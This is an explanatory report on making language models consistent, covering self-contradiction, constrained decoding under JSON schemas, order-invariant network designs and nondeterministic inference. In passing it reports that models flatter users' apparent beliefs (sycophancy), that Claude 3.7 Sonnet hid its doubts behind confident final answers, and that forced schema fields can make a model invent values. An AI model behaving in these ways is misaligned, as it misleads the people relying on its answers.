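# Enforcing consistency in language models by design or by training

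## What consistency means and where it can be imposed

Language models sometimes contradict themselves. A model may answer a question differently when the user rewords it or asks it again. Researchers have proposed two broad remedies, which are to build the system so that certain contradictions cannot happen or to train the model until contradictions become rare. People who favour training argue that hand-built rules cover only a little of what a model does and may make the model less flexible.

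Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues give an example of such a contradiction in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, whether the Indian film *Taal* came out later than another Indian film, *Puratchikkaaran*, and it answered yes in all 25 runs. When they swapped the titles, it answered yes in 23 of 25 runs. The model correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 throughout, but it dated *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 under one question and after 1999 under the other. Asked five times for that date alone, it gave 2008, 1987, 1987, 2008–2009 and 2013, so it evidently did not know. It expressed some doubt in about a third of its written reasoning but in none of its final answers.

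### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its neural network is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. Another piece of software, the decoder, picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text. The random picking is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is.

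The weights come from training. In the first and longest stage, developers adjust them so that the network gives high probability to the actual next token in an enormous collection of text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this objective rewards likely text whether or not it is true. Where sources disagree, the model learns both versions, and which one it produces depends on the phrasing of the question or on random sampling.

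Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also apply preference tuning, in which people or other models judge which of several responses is best, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. Mohsin and colleagues note that human judges often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, which may be part of the reason Claude's doubts about *Puratchikkaaran* never reached the user. Both steps normally score each response separately, so two answers that conflict can both get the top score. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this observation to argue for a different kind of training.

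Lowering the temperature, which makes sampling less random, hardly reduced the contradictions when Arcuschin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They assembled 4,834 pairs of questions like the one about the films, and counted a pair as a failure only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards yes or towards no. The model failed on about 13% of pairs at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0.

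### Three kinds of consistency

A model is consistent when its outputs on related inputs relate to each other as they should. The right relation depends on how the inputs differ, and the main cases have their own names.

Reproducibility means that the same input gives the same output on every run. Claude's five attempts at one release date did not meet this standard. For long documents, it is often more useful to let the wording vary and require only that the reported content stay the same. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares only the numbers when a model writes up the same statistical results several times.

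Invariance means that the output stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter. Formally, f(g(x)) = f(x) for every input x, where f is the model and g is a change such as paraphrasing the input or shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question. Pres and colleagues count sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, as a breach of invariance, because the user's opinion on a factual question should not affect the answer.

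A set of answers is logically consistent if they can all be true together. Claude's answers about the two films are inconsistent because the films cannot each have come out later than the other. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) gives some examples of what consistency requires. If a model accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal, it must accept that a golden retriever is a mammal (transitivity). It must also accept exactly one of a statement and its negation. If it accepts both P and "if P then Q", it must accept Q (implication).

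There is no sharp line between invariance and logic. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) rewrote simple questions, mostly in ways that should not change the answer, and some of the rewrites take a little logic to understand. One rewrite added two negations to a question about whether cats are mammals. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered both the original and the rewrite correctly in 98.7% of cases when the rewrite only changed the sentence to the passive voice, and in 72.4% when the rewrite was a contrapositive, which turns "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P". Because both answers had to be correct, a model that made the same mistake twice would count as inconsistent. But GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, so repeated mistakes can explain very little of the gap.

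*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In every Qwen, Llama and Gemma model tested, with or without evidence provided, the inconsistency between responses to a claim and to its negation was larger than the change in response when the claim was paraphrased. Consistency under paraphrase therefore does not guarantee consistency under negation.

Pres and colleagues put all of these cases into one form. Let R be a relation between inputs x₁, …, xₙ and S a relation between the matching outputs y₁, …, yₙ. The requirement is

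R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ)

or in words, whenever R holds between the inputs, S must hold between the outputs. They turn this into a score, φ, which is 0 when the implication holds and −1 when it fails. If R does not hold, the implication is true automatically, so a model loses nothing by giving different answers to unrelated questions.

For invariance, R is x₂ = g(x₁) and S is y₂ = y₁. For reproducibility, R reduces to x₂ = x₁. In the film example, R holds when the second question is the first with the titles swapped, and S holds when the two answers are not both yes. Both answers can be no if the films came out on the same day. The formula allows for n inputs because transitivity needs three.

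The formula does not depend on whether outputs are true. A model that always dated *Puratchikkaaran* to 1987 would satisfy it even if the film came out in another year. In this report, an output is valid if it obeys the constraint, and correct if it is true or solves the task.

### Where a constraint can go

An engineer can impose a relation in the network, in the decoder, in software outside the model, or in the training objective.

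Building consistency into the network means arranging its arithmetic so that irrelevant differences in the input cannot affect the output. In the simplest example, a network adds its inputs together before doing anything else, so their order cannot affect the output. A special final layer can similarly enforce logical rules. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) describes one, by Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, that fits on top of any neural network and always satisfies its constraints, provided they have a certain layered form.

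Constrained decoding imposes consistency at the decoder by removing tokens that would break a formal rule before each token is chosen. If the output must be valid JSON, a common data format, the decoder removes every token that could not continue a valid JSON document and samples from the rest. *ChopChop* (2025) defines constrained decoding as requiring that, at every step, the text so far can still be completed into something that obeys the rule. The guarantee is only as reliable as the program that checks this.

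An external constraint layer is software outside the model that fixes, filters or corrects what the model may assert. Some layers act on finished answers, for instance by passing a batch of them to a logic solver. Fan and colleagues intervene before the model writes anything, using a claim ledger, which is a stored list of permitted claims. Each entry includes the claim's evidence, numbers, direction (whether the treatment raised or lowered the outcome) and the strongest language allowed. The model writes only the prose that connects these claims.

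A developer can impose consistency through training by adding a penalty to the existing training objective for breaking the consistency relation. Consistency training is fine-tuning of this kind, which rewards a model for behaving similarly on related inputs. It makes violations less likely, but nothing blocks them once training ends.

A soft constraint is a training penalty that makes breaking a rule less likely but not impossible, while a hard constraint is a rule the system cannot break, whatever its weights. *HardNet* (2024) similarly contrasts penalties, which are easy to add but guarantee nothing, with constraints in the output layer, which hold by construction. "Architecture" here covers the network, the decoder and the outside layer, since all three can carry hard constraints. Some people, including Pres and colleagues, use the word only for the network.

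The same rule can be imposed in more than one place. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, worked with a model that translates sentences into formal graphs of their meaning, and wrote one checker for whether a graph is well formed. Zhang used it to restrict decoding, to filter or repair finished outputs, and to penalise illegal tokens during training. The penalty helped early on but mattered less over time, because ordinary training was already making those tokens less likely. With limited training data and no penalty, their share of the probability fell from 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of training, whereas a decoder that blocks them sets it to zero.

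### Guarantees and rates

A guarantee is a property that holds for every input within a stated scope. A high measured rate of consistency is not a guarantee, because rare failures add up over many inputs. Suppose a model agrees with itself on 99.9% of related pairs of questions and failures are independent. The chance of at least one contradiction in 1,000 pairs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and in 10,000 pairs a contradiction is almost certain. To bring the chance below 1% over 1,000 pairs, the rate would have to be about 99.999%. In *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which required models to get elementary questions right on every repeat and every close variant, the five best models averaged 85.8%.

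Real failures are not independent, though. Zhang drew eight unconstrained outputs per sentence from a model with little training data, and for 10.2% of sentences all eight were invalid, 13 times the share that independence predicts. If a model always fails on half of its inputs and never on the other half, eight tries in a row will all fail for 50% of inputs. Treating the tries as independent, each with a 50% chance of failure, would predict only 0.4%. Because failures cluster, the 63% figure is too high for a user whose thousand questions avoid the inputs where the model tends to fail, and far too low for a user whose questions are concentrated there. Asking again does not help the second user much either.

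Guarantees, too, are limited in scope. Zhang also tested a decoder that blocked every illegal token. With output capped at 68 tokens, it produced a valid graph for only 93.5% of sentences. In the other cases, every token was legal, but the output hit the cap before the graph was complete. A second decoder, which always kept a checked way of finishing in reserve, reached 100% under the same cap. Even this decoder guarantees only that the graph is well formed, not that it captures the meaning of the sentence.

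### One output or several

Consistency mostly concerns relations between several outputs, whereas well-formed JSON is a property of a single output that a checker can verify by reading it. Each of Claude's two yes answers about the films is acceptable on its own, so a checker that reads one answer at a time will not find the inconsistency.

People who verify software call a relation between several runs of a program, such as consistency between its answers, a hyperproperty. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) studies software that watches a running system and corrects its output whenever it is about to break such a relation. The paper describes a working method for a known number of runs side by side. For runs that arrive one after another with no known limit, it proves that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm handles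 every case. This is partly because a finished run can't be changed, so the enforcer has to allow for every input that might still come. A chatbot is in much the same position once it has answered one user, because it can't change that answer to fit what later users ask.

Their proof concerns systems with exact specifications in a formal logic, which are very different from conversation, and they do give algorithms for simpler kinds of rules. Some relations between outputs are easy to enforce. A program can guarantee identical replies to identically worded questions by storing every answer and looking it up. This fails when a question is reworded, because something must first recognise that the two questions are related.

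Methods for enforcing consistency differ in whether they can compare answers. An ordinary constrained decoder works on one text at a time, whereas an outside layer can collect and compare several answers, and a training objective can score answers in pairs. A network with the right symmetry needs no comparison, because f(g(x)) = f(x) holds for each input x, where g is a change that should not affect the answer. But this works only when an engineer can specify g exactly, which is possible for reordering a list but not for rewording a text while keeping its meaning.

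## The case for enforcement, starting with restricted decoding

People who want consistency enforced argue that an enforced rule guarantees it even on inputs that nobody thought to test. With a trained model, developers can only estimate how often it makes mistakes by testing it on a sample of inputs.

A model's success rate can depend heavily on the sample of tasks. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected JSON schemas from real software. A schema describes what a JSON document must contain, such as a field called "price" that holds a number. They asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to write matching documents, given only instructions and two examples. It succeeded for 90% of the schemas for function calls, which are requests that a model sends to other software. It succeeded for only 13% of a set of schemas with 100 to 500 fields each, so a developer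 who had tested only function calls would have badly overestimated how well the model handled these schemas.

Enforced rules are also easier to inspect and change. A developer can read a schema or show it to an auditor, and an edit to one line applies from the next request. The same schema still works if the developer switches models. A rule learned in training is spread across billions of weights, where nobody can look it up, and changing it means retraining and retesting the model.

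Constrained decoding is the most widely used form of enforcement, so it is a good place to test these claims.

### How the decoder applies a schema

The decoder needs a list of permitted tokens at every step, and the list changes as the text grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the company produces this list. Software first converts the developer's schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines exactly which texts are allowed. This type of grammar can describe structures nested inside each other to any depth. Some other tools use a finite-state machine, which is simpler but has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count an unlimited number of open brackets.

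While the model writes, the software tracks which state of the grammar the text has reached. A token is permitted if adding it leaves text that could still begin at least one allowed document. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so the usual shortcut, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to compute the permitted tokens for each state once per schema and then look them up.

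The network gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Before that happens, the decoder sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero. The remaining probabilities grow in proportion until they add up to 1. If p(v) is the network's original probability for token v, and M is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

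q(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summed over every u in M, if v is in M

q(v) = 0 otherwise

The decoder samples from q, adds the chosen token to the text, updates its place in the grammar and repeats. Choosing tokens one at a time this way can distort the relative probabilities the model gives to complete texts, and it sometimes lowers accuracy. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) tries to fix this problem.

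### One JSON object, token by token

OpenAI illustrates the method with a schema for an object with one field, "value", which must hold a number. Suppose a developer uses this schema to ask a model for the price on a receipt, and the correct answer is 4.98. The table shows one run with invented probabilities. Tokens not shown have a probability of zero.

| Text so far | Network's probabilities | After masking | Chosen |
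|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `The` 0.70, `{"` 0.30 | `{"` 1.00 | `{"` |
| `{"` | `price` 0.60, `value` 0.40 | `value` 1.00 | `value` |
| `{"value` | `":` 1.00 | `":` 1.00 | `":` |
| `{"value":` | `"$` 0.60, `4` 0.30, `5` 0.10 | `4` 0.75, `5` 0.25 | `4` |
| `{"value":4` | `.` 0.90, `,` 0.10 | `.` 1.00 | `.` |
| `{"value":4.` | `98` 0.95, `89` 0.05 | `98` 0.95, `89` 0.05 | `98` |
| `{"value":4.98` | `}` 0.80, `dollars` 0.20 | `}` 1.00 | `}` |
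| `{"value":4.98}` | end of text 0.90, `Enjoy` 0.10 | end of text 1.00 | end of text |

In the fourth row, the network gives the highest probability to a quotation mark, which would start the price as text, "$4.98". A number cannot begin with a quotation mark, so the decoder removes that token and shares its probability between 4 and 5. In the fifth row, the decoder removes the comma because it would introduce a second field, which the schema forbids.

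The grammar does not distinguish right digits from wrong ones. With these probabilities, every run produces a valid object, but only about 71% (0.75 × 0.95) produce the right price.

The schema also fixes the text up to the colon, so a decoder can write that part without running the network. Guidance, an open-source tool, does this. Geng and colleagues found that it cut the median time per token on the function-call schemas from 15.4 milliseconds to 6.4.

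### OpenAI's figures from 2024

OpenAI launched its version of constrained decoding in August 2024. On its own test of complex schemas, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the schema less than 40% of the time, while a new version of GPT-4o with constrained decoding matched it 100% of the time. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand complicated schemas, and reported that it scored 93% without constrained decoding.

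The comparison between 40% and 100% overstates the effect of constrained decoding, because a newer model and better training produced most of the gain. The decoder added the last seven percentage points, which matter a lot when one program passes its output to another. If each call succeeds 93% of the time and failures are independent, a task that needs 20 calls in a row would finish without a format error only 23% of the time. OpenAI itself judged that 93% fell short of what developers need to build robust applications.

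Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found a similar pattern in five small models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Without constraints, two of the models matched the schema on 11 of 14 tasks, two on 13 and one on all 14. With either of two constrained decoders, all five matched it on every task. Some answers also became correct. Two of the models had written receipt prices as text, as in the example above, and when the decoder forced them to write a number, they wrote the right one. The accuracy of one Llama model with a billion weights rose from 77% to 99% with the better decoder. Fourteen tasks is a small test, but it shows that a format rule can sometimes help a model use knowledge it already had.

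### What providers offer in 2026

Open-source tools already offered restricted decoding for models that people run themselves when OpenAI launched its feature. Anthropic followed in late 2025 with a public test for two Claude models, announced in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*. The company now offers the feature on all its models, according to its developer guide, *Structured outputs*. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Google's *Structured outputs* are similar guides for those companies' current models.

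OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each support a different part of JSON Schema. OpenAI lets a schema set a minimum or maximum for a number and refer to itself, which is useful for nested structures such as web pages. Anthropic allows neither. Google accepts numerical limits but may reject schemas that are very large or deeply nested.

Complex schemas are a problem because the grammar has to cover every permitted combination. Anthropic warns that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, so it allows at most 24 optional fields and stops compiling any schema that takes more than three minutes.

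Anthropic's server returns an error if a schema contains an unsupported rule. Most of the company's programming libraries avoid the error by rewriting the schema first. For a field that must hold an integer of at least 100, the library has the decoder enforce only "integer" and adds the limit to the field's written description, which the model may or may not follow. Some of the libraries then check the finished answer against the original rule. A developer who doesn't read the guide may think that the decoder enforces the whole schema.

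### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee also depends on whether the decoder implements the schema correctly. Geng and colleagues ran four open-source decoders on the official JSON Schema tests, which cover 45 features. XGrammar allowed at least one forbidden document for 38 of them, and Guidance for only one. They also measured how often each decoder accepted a schema and how often the output then matched it. For schemas with 100 to 500 fields, Guidance accepted 60%, and its output matched 69% of those, with some of the failures due to a time limit. OpenAI's decoder accepted only 9% of these schemas but matched all the ones it accepted. These figures, from January 2025, suggest that OpenAI kept its guarantee reliable by supporting fewer schemas, which is a reasonable trade if the developer's schema is one of them.

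Even with a correct decoder, the output may never reach its closing bracket. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that an answer that hits the length limit may be incomplete and therefore invalid. Willison's blog post about the 2024 launch, *OpenAI*, quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who described failures under the new system as "rarer but more catastrophic". A model can get stuck writing text that the decoder allows without ever closing the object, and the customer waits until it hits the limit and pays for every token. Zhang's second decoder avoids this problem because it kept a checked way of finishing in reserve. Anthropic advises trying again with a higher limit.

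Refusals are a deliberate exception. If Claude declines a request for safety reasons, its refusal doesn't have to follow the schema, and the response carries a label so that the developer's program can detect it. OpenAI does the same.

Anthropic's version does not guarantee correct capitalisation when a field must hold one of a fixed list of values. If the list contains "Conversation topic 3", the output may contain "Conversation Topic 3", with no warning in the response. A program that compares the two strings exactly will treat the answer as unknown.

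For most users, false content in valid fields is a bigger problem than any of these gaps. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models could extract facts from documents into a given schema. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, matched the schema 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of individual values right. Accuracy fell sharply on long, messy material. The best model got 83.0% of values right on short passages of text and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

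The strict scoring gave no credit to a model that wrote "United States" where the answer key had "American", or that listed the right items in the wrong order. When the researchers gave partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4's score rose to 86.9%, but wrong values were still far more common than broken schemas. In one reported error, which no schema could have caught, a model listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist".

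Chavan gives two more examples, from a task that called for a web search followed by an email. The smallest model requested only the search, with or without constrained decoding, because the schema required at least one action, not two. Another model requested both actions under constrained decoding and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

OpenAI warns that a schema can lead a model to invent values, because the model will try to fit the schema even when the input has nothing to do with it. Claude did not know when *Puratchikkaaran* came out, and a schema with a required field for the year would have forced it to name one. A careful developer lets the field be empty, which makes an honest answer possible but does not guarantee one.

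### Rules about order

A decoder can enforce the order of content as well as its form. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025), for example, can make a sentence mention a dog, then a frisbee, then a catch. It requires no retraining and works with any model that produces its output step by step.

The user writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. Software turns the rule into a finite automaton, a map of states with one starting point and one or more finishing points, and measures how far each state is from a finish. In one example, the text must contain both "cat" and "politician" before it ends. "Cat" takes one token, "politician" takes three and the end marker takes one, so the starting state is five tokens from the finish. After "cat" the distance is four, after "politician" it is two, and after both it is one. If the text ends before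 both words appear, it enters a state with no path to a finish, so the distance is infinite.

The decoder then runs a beam search, developing several candidate texts side by side and keeping the most promising ones. At every step it deletes any candidate whose distance to the finish is greater than the number of tokens left. It also favours tokens that bring a candidate closer to the finish, increasingly so as the limit approaches. Collura and colleagues prove that the result obeys the rule whenever the length limit leaves room for a text that does. They do not guarantee that it is the most probable such text, and a complicated rule can produce an automaton too large to be practical.

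In a test where each sentence had to use given words in a given order, a Llama model with 8 billion weights followed the order every time with this decoder. With instructions alone, OpenAI's much larger GPT-4 followed it 83.3% of the time and GPT-4o 73.9%. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, followed it 99.8% of the time without enforcement. The experiment did not include the Llama model without the decoder, so it does not measure how much the decoder added.

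Their experiment with pictures is closer to the question of whether several answers agree. A small network labelled photographs of clothes one after another, and the rules described possible outfits. Under these rules, for instance, nobody could wear sneakers and sandals together or put on sandals before trousers. The network labelled 64.1% of the sequences entirely correctly without the rules and 80.7% with them. When two labels conflicted, the search could keep the one to which the network gave a higher probability and change the other. This worked because the correct labels for every sequence in the test obeyed the rules. If some of the outfits had broken the rules, the search would have changed correct labels to wrong ones.

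### Making two answers agree

The search could use each clothes label to correct the others because it produced all of them together. Constrained decoding does not make answers consistent when a model writes them separately. A grammar that limits each reply to yes or no would have accepted all 48 of Claude's yes answers about the two Indian films.

A developer who knows that two related questions are coming, such as "Did A come out before B?" and "Did B come out before A?", can put them in one request and allow only compatible pairs of answers. The schema then has a field that must hold one of these two objects:

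```
{"A_before_B": "yes", "B_before_A": "no"}
{"A_before_B": "no", "B_before_A": "yes"}
```

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all support the schema keyword this needs, `anyOf`, which lets a field take one of several listed forms. The model chooses its first answer freely. If it picks "yes", every permitted continuation has "no" as the second answer, so the decoder removes "yes" from the options and the model cannot contradict itself. If A and B could have come out on the same day, the developer should add a third pair, with "no" twice, because otherwise the grammar would rule out the true answer.

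This remedy is only partial, because the first answer now decides the second. OpenAI produces fields in the order the schema lists them, so a developer can change the outcome by accident. Suppose a model says yes to "A before B" every time and yes to "B before A" 92% of the time, as Claude did for the two questions about the films, and that it answers the first question in a joint request as it would alone. Asked the questions separately, it contradicts itself in 92% of pairs. Asked them jointly with "A before B" first, it always puts A first. If the fields are reversed, it puts B first 92% of the time. Each joint output is logically consistent, but two people whose requests list the fields in different orders will usually get opposite answers. A beam search that compared the two complete pairs would at least take both of the model's tendencies into account, as the beam search for the clothes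 labels did.

The method also requires someone to list the related questions in advance and work out which answers are compatible, because the software compiles the grammar before the model writes its first token. This is realistic for a program that fills in the same form thousands of times, but not for a chatbot, because nobody can list what its users will ask.

Listing the compatible answers quickly becomes impractical too. Ten films make 45 pairs, and a yes-or-no question about each pair gives about 35 trillion combinations of answers. Only 3,628,800 of those combinations match a possible order of release, but that is still far too many to write into a schema, which OpenAI limits to 5,000 fields. A developer who has all ten films at the start can ask the model for one list in order of release and let ordinary code work out the answer for each pair. If the questions arrive one at a time,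 the developer has to collect the answers and use other software, such as a logic solver, to check them for contradictions.

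## Networks that cannot react to order, and runs that repeat exactly

A constrained decoder filters a network's output but doesn't change the network. A model that tends to pick the first option in a list will still do so when its output is constrained to valid JSON. Some researchers therefore change the network so that the order of the options cannot affect its answer.

Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested how the order of answer options affects LLaVA, an older open model that reads images as well as text. They showed it a clock with a cartoon character on it and offered four names. LLaVA correctly chose Mickey Mouse, the second name. When they shuffled the other three names and left Mickey Mouse second, it chose Bugs Bunny. Across 191 questions about images, each with two or four lettered options, LLaVA gave the same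 answer in every order for only 17%.

### How a network keeps track of order

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a new vector, a weighted average of information from other tokens. The network computes the weights by scoring how relevant each token is to every other token.

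Order affects this calculation in two ways. Position encodings make the scores depend on each token's place in the sequence. The attention mask determines which tokens each token can draw on. Most language models use a causal mask, which limits a token to itself and the tokens before it. In a list of options, the vectors for each option therefore contain information about the earlier options but not the later ones.

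A model could ignore order if it learned to put any shuffled list back into a standard order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a causal transformer made only of attention layers cannot learn this, even when the input describes how the list was shuffled, because the mask stops information from flowing from later tokens to earlier ones. This is one reason to change the mask instead of relying on training, though training might still work, because real models have other layers too and there may be other ways to ignore order.

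### Set-LLM's four changes

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, start with an existing model and make four changes:

1. They remove the position encodings.
2. They replace the causal mask with one that lets every token in the prompt draw on every other.
3. They number the tokens again, but start every option from the same number.
4. They block attention between tokens in different options.

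The first change alone is not enough, because the causal mask still reveals the order. After the second, the network's input is an unordered bag of words, so it processes "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identically. With both changes, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, scored 32% on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

The third change restores word order within the question and within each option. If the question takes up positions 0 to 5, every option starts at position 6, so no option comes first.

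Egressy and Stühmer use two short inputs to show why the fourth change is necessary. In the first, Paris is great and London is awful, and in the second the adjectives are swapped. With shared numbering, "Paris" and "London" have the same position, and so do "great" and "awful". Both inputs therefore contain the same words at the same positions, so a network in which every token can attend to every other must treat them identically. Once the mask blocks attention between the two statements, "great" can attend to "Paris" only in the first input and to "London" only in the second, so the network can distinguish the two inputs.

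### Why the order cannot matter

The proof depends on how reordering the options affects the output of one attention layer. Let X be a matrix with one token vector per row, and let P be the matrix that rearranges those rows to match the new order. The layer's output is AXW, where A contains the attention weights and W is a fixed matrix learned in training.

Each token keeps its position number when its option moves, so the new input is PX, the same rows in a different order. The score between two tokens depends only on their vectors, so it moves with them. The mask depends only on whether two tokens belong to different options in the same list, which reordering does not change. The new attention weights are therefore PAPᵀ, where Pᵀ reverses the reordering, and the new output is

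(PAPᵀ)(PX)W = PAXW

because PᵀP cancels out. The result has the same rows as the old output, in the new order. Mathematicians call this property equivariance. It holds for every layer in turn, so the reordering never does more than move rows around. The token from which the model predicts its answer lies outside the options and does not move, so its vector stays the same, and so do the probabilities for the answer.

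This is guaranteed for every question and every order, whatever the values of the weights.

### Results, and two simpler methods

Egressy and Stühmer tested five Gemma and Llama models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights on four multiple-choice datasets. They trained an ordinary version and a Set-LLM version of each model on the same data. For each question they tried every order of the options, except on one dataset with five options per question, where they tried 24 of the 120 orders. They calculated the average accuracy across the orders tried and the share of questions that the model answered correctly in all of them.

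The table shows the results for Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge. Voting means running the ordinary model on every order and taking the most common answer.

| Method | Runs per question with four options | Average accuracy | Correct in every order | Time for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 56.3% | 26.9% | 358 seconds |
| Ordinary model with voting | 24 | about 60% | about 60% | 8,621 seconds |
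| Set-LLM | 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 365 seconds |

Across all models and datasets, Set-LLM had a higher average accuracy than the ordinary model in 18 of 20 comparisons. In all 20, it had more questions that it answered correctly in every order.

The gap between 27% and 65% exaggerates the new design's benefit. If a developer sorted the options alphabetically before every request, the ordinary model would also give the same answer whatever order they arrived in, probably with an accuracy close to its average of 56%. Set-LLM gains about nine percentage points over that. But sorting does not remove the model's bias. A model that favours the first option would now favour options early in the alphabet, which is a serious problem if it is choosing between job applicants. Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, also objects that sorting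 needs a standard order that suits the task.

Voting deals with the bias more directly, because every option appears in every position equally often. It requires no retraining and works on models whose weights are secret. On ARC-Challenge, it was more accurate than Set-LLM for the three largest models, by 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points, although Set-LLM was more accurate in 16 of the 20 comparisons overall.

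Voting over every order takes many runs, because a list of k options has k! orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). Four options need 24 runs, five need 120 and ten need more than 3.6 million. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation by processing the question once and reusing the result for every order. This saves up to 54.4% of the tokens, but the number of orders still grows as fast. Voting over only some of the orders takes fewer runs but loses the guarantee. For example, if a developer only rotates the list, so that each option takes each position once, two starting orders that are not rotations of each other can still produce different winners.

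Guda and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give each option the same probability in every order. The fine-tuned models need only one run per question. Fine-tuning reduced their measure of order bias by 58% on average, whereas averaging the probabilities over all orders reduces it to zero.

### Does Set-LLM cost nothing?

Egressy and Stühmer's method lost little or no accuracy or speed in their tests. It has other drawbacks, although they write that their results show that "no trade-offs are necessary".

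The network has to be retrained because it was not originally trained with this kind of mask or numbering. Before training on each dataset, the researchers trained the models on about 10,000 extra examples of instructions and answers. These raised Set-LLM's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by seven percentage points and the ordinary Gemma's by one. Without them, Set-LLM scored 57.8%, slightly less than voting with an ordinary model that also lacked the extra training. This training took less than two hours on one graphics processor (GPU) for Gemma 2B, but nobody knows how much a model hundreds of times larger would need.

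Cheng and colleagues made similar changes to three small models that read images, and their average accuracy fell. The researchers recovered accuracy by training each altered model to imitate the original's probabilities. The altered models then answered about as many questions correctly in every order as voting did, or more, and they needed only one run per question.

Set-LLM also needs software to mark where each option begins and ends. This is easy for a program that fills in a form, but not for a chat message that mentions three restaurants in passing. Without marked options, Set-LLM processes the prompt as an ordinary sequence and doesn't guarantee that the order of the options won't affect the output. The options also can't have numbers or letters, because labels would give them an order again, so an option such as "both A and B" has to be rewritten.

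Blocking attention between options may make it harder to compare them. In Set-LLM, the answer can still draw on all the options together. Amit's design is stricter. It scores each option separately, and the options affect each other only when the network turns the scores into probabilities. Amit tested it on three small models choosing an action from a list. The share of cases in which reordering changed the choice fell from 8.3% to 0.1%, 18.2% to 1.2% and 7.2% to 0.7%. Accuracy on the main test rose slightly for two models and by three points for the other. But the ordinary design did better on some yes-or-no decisions and some long lists, and Amit suggests that comparing options directly helps with certain decisions.

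Amit also tried the two main changes separately on the first model. Blocking attention alone reduced changed choices to 3.8%. Restarting the numbering alone increased them to 12.2%, which is worse than the unmodified model.

Egressy and Stühmer tested the design only on multiple-choice questions, but they suggest that it could also help a model read a set of retrieved documents or judge several answers from other models.

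Ignoring option order also makes mistakes harder to notice. On ARC-Challenge, Set-LLM was wrong in every order for 35% of questions. The ordinary model was right in every order for 27% of questions, and on the rest it was right in about 40% of orders on average. A user who shuffles the options and asks again will often see the ordinary model change its answer, which is a useful warning. Egressy and Stühmer found that answers with more votes were generally more likely to be right. Set-LLM gives the same answer in every order, so shuffling provides no such warning, although the probabilities it assigns to the options may still indicate some uncertainty.

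Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Egressy and Stühmer trained their models with 16-bit numbers, which are fast but imprecise, and had to switch to slower 32-bit numbers for testing, where they saw no answers change with order. Both rows for single runs in the table above use 32-bit numbers, so their nearly equal times do not include the slowdown from switching. Rounding may also explain the few changed choices that remained in Amit's tests, which used 16-bit numbers for most of the calculation.

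### Why the same question can get different answers

Rounding also affects people who never reorder anything. The same prompt can produce different texts even at a temperature of zero, where the decoder always picks the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab reported giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

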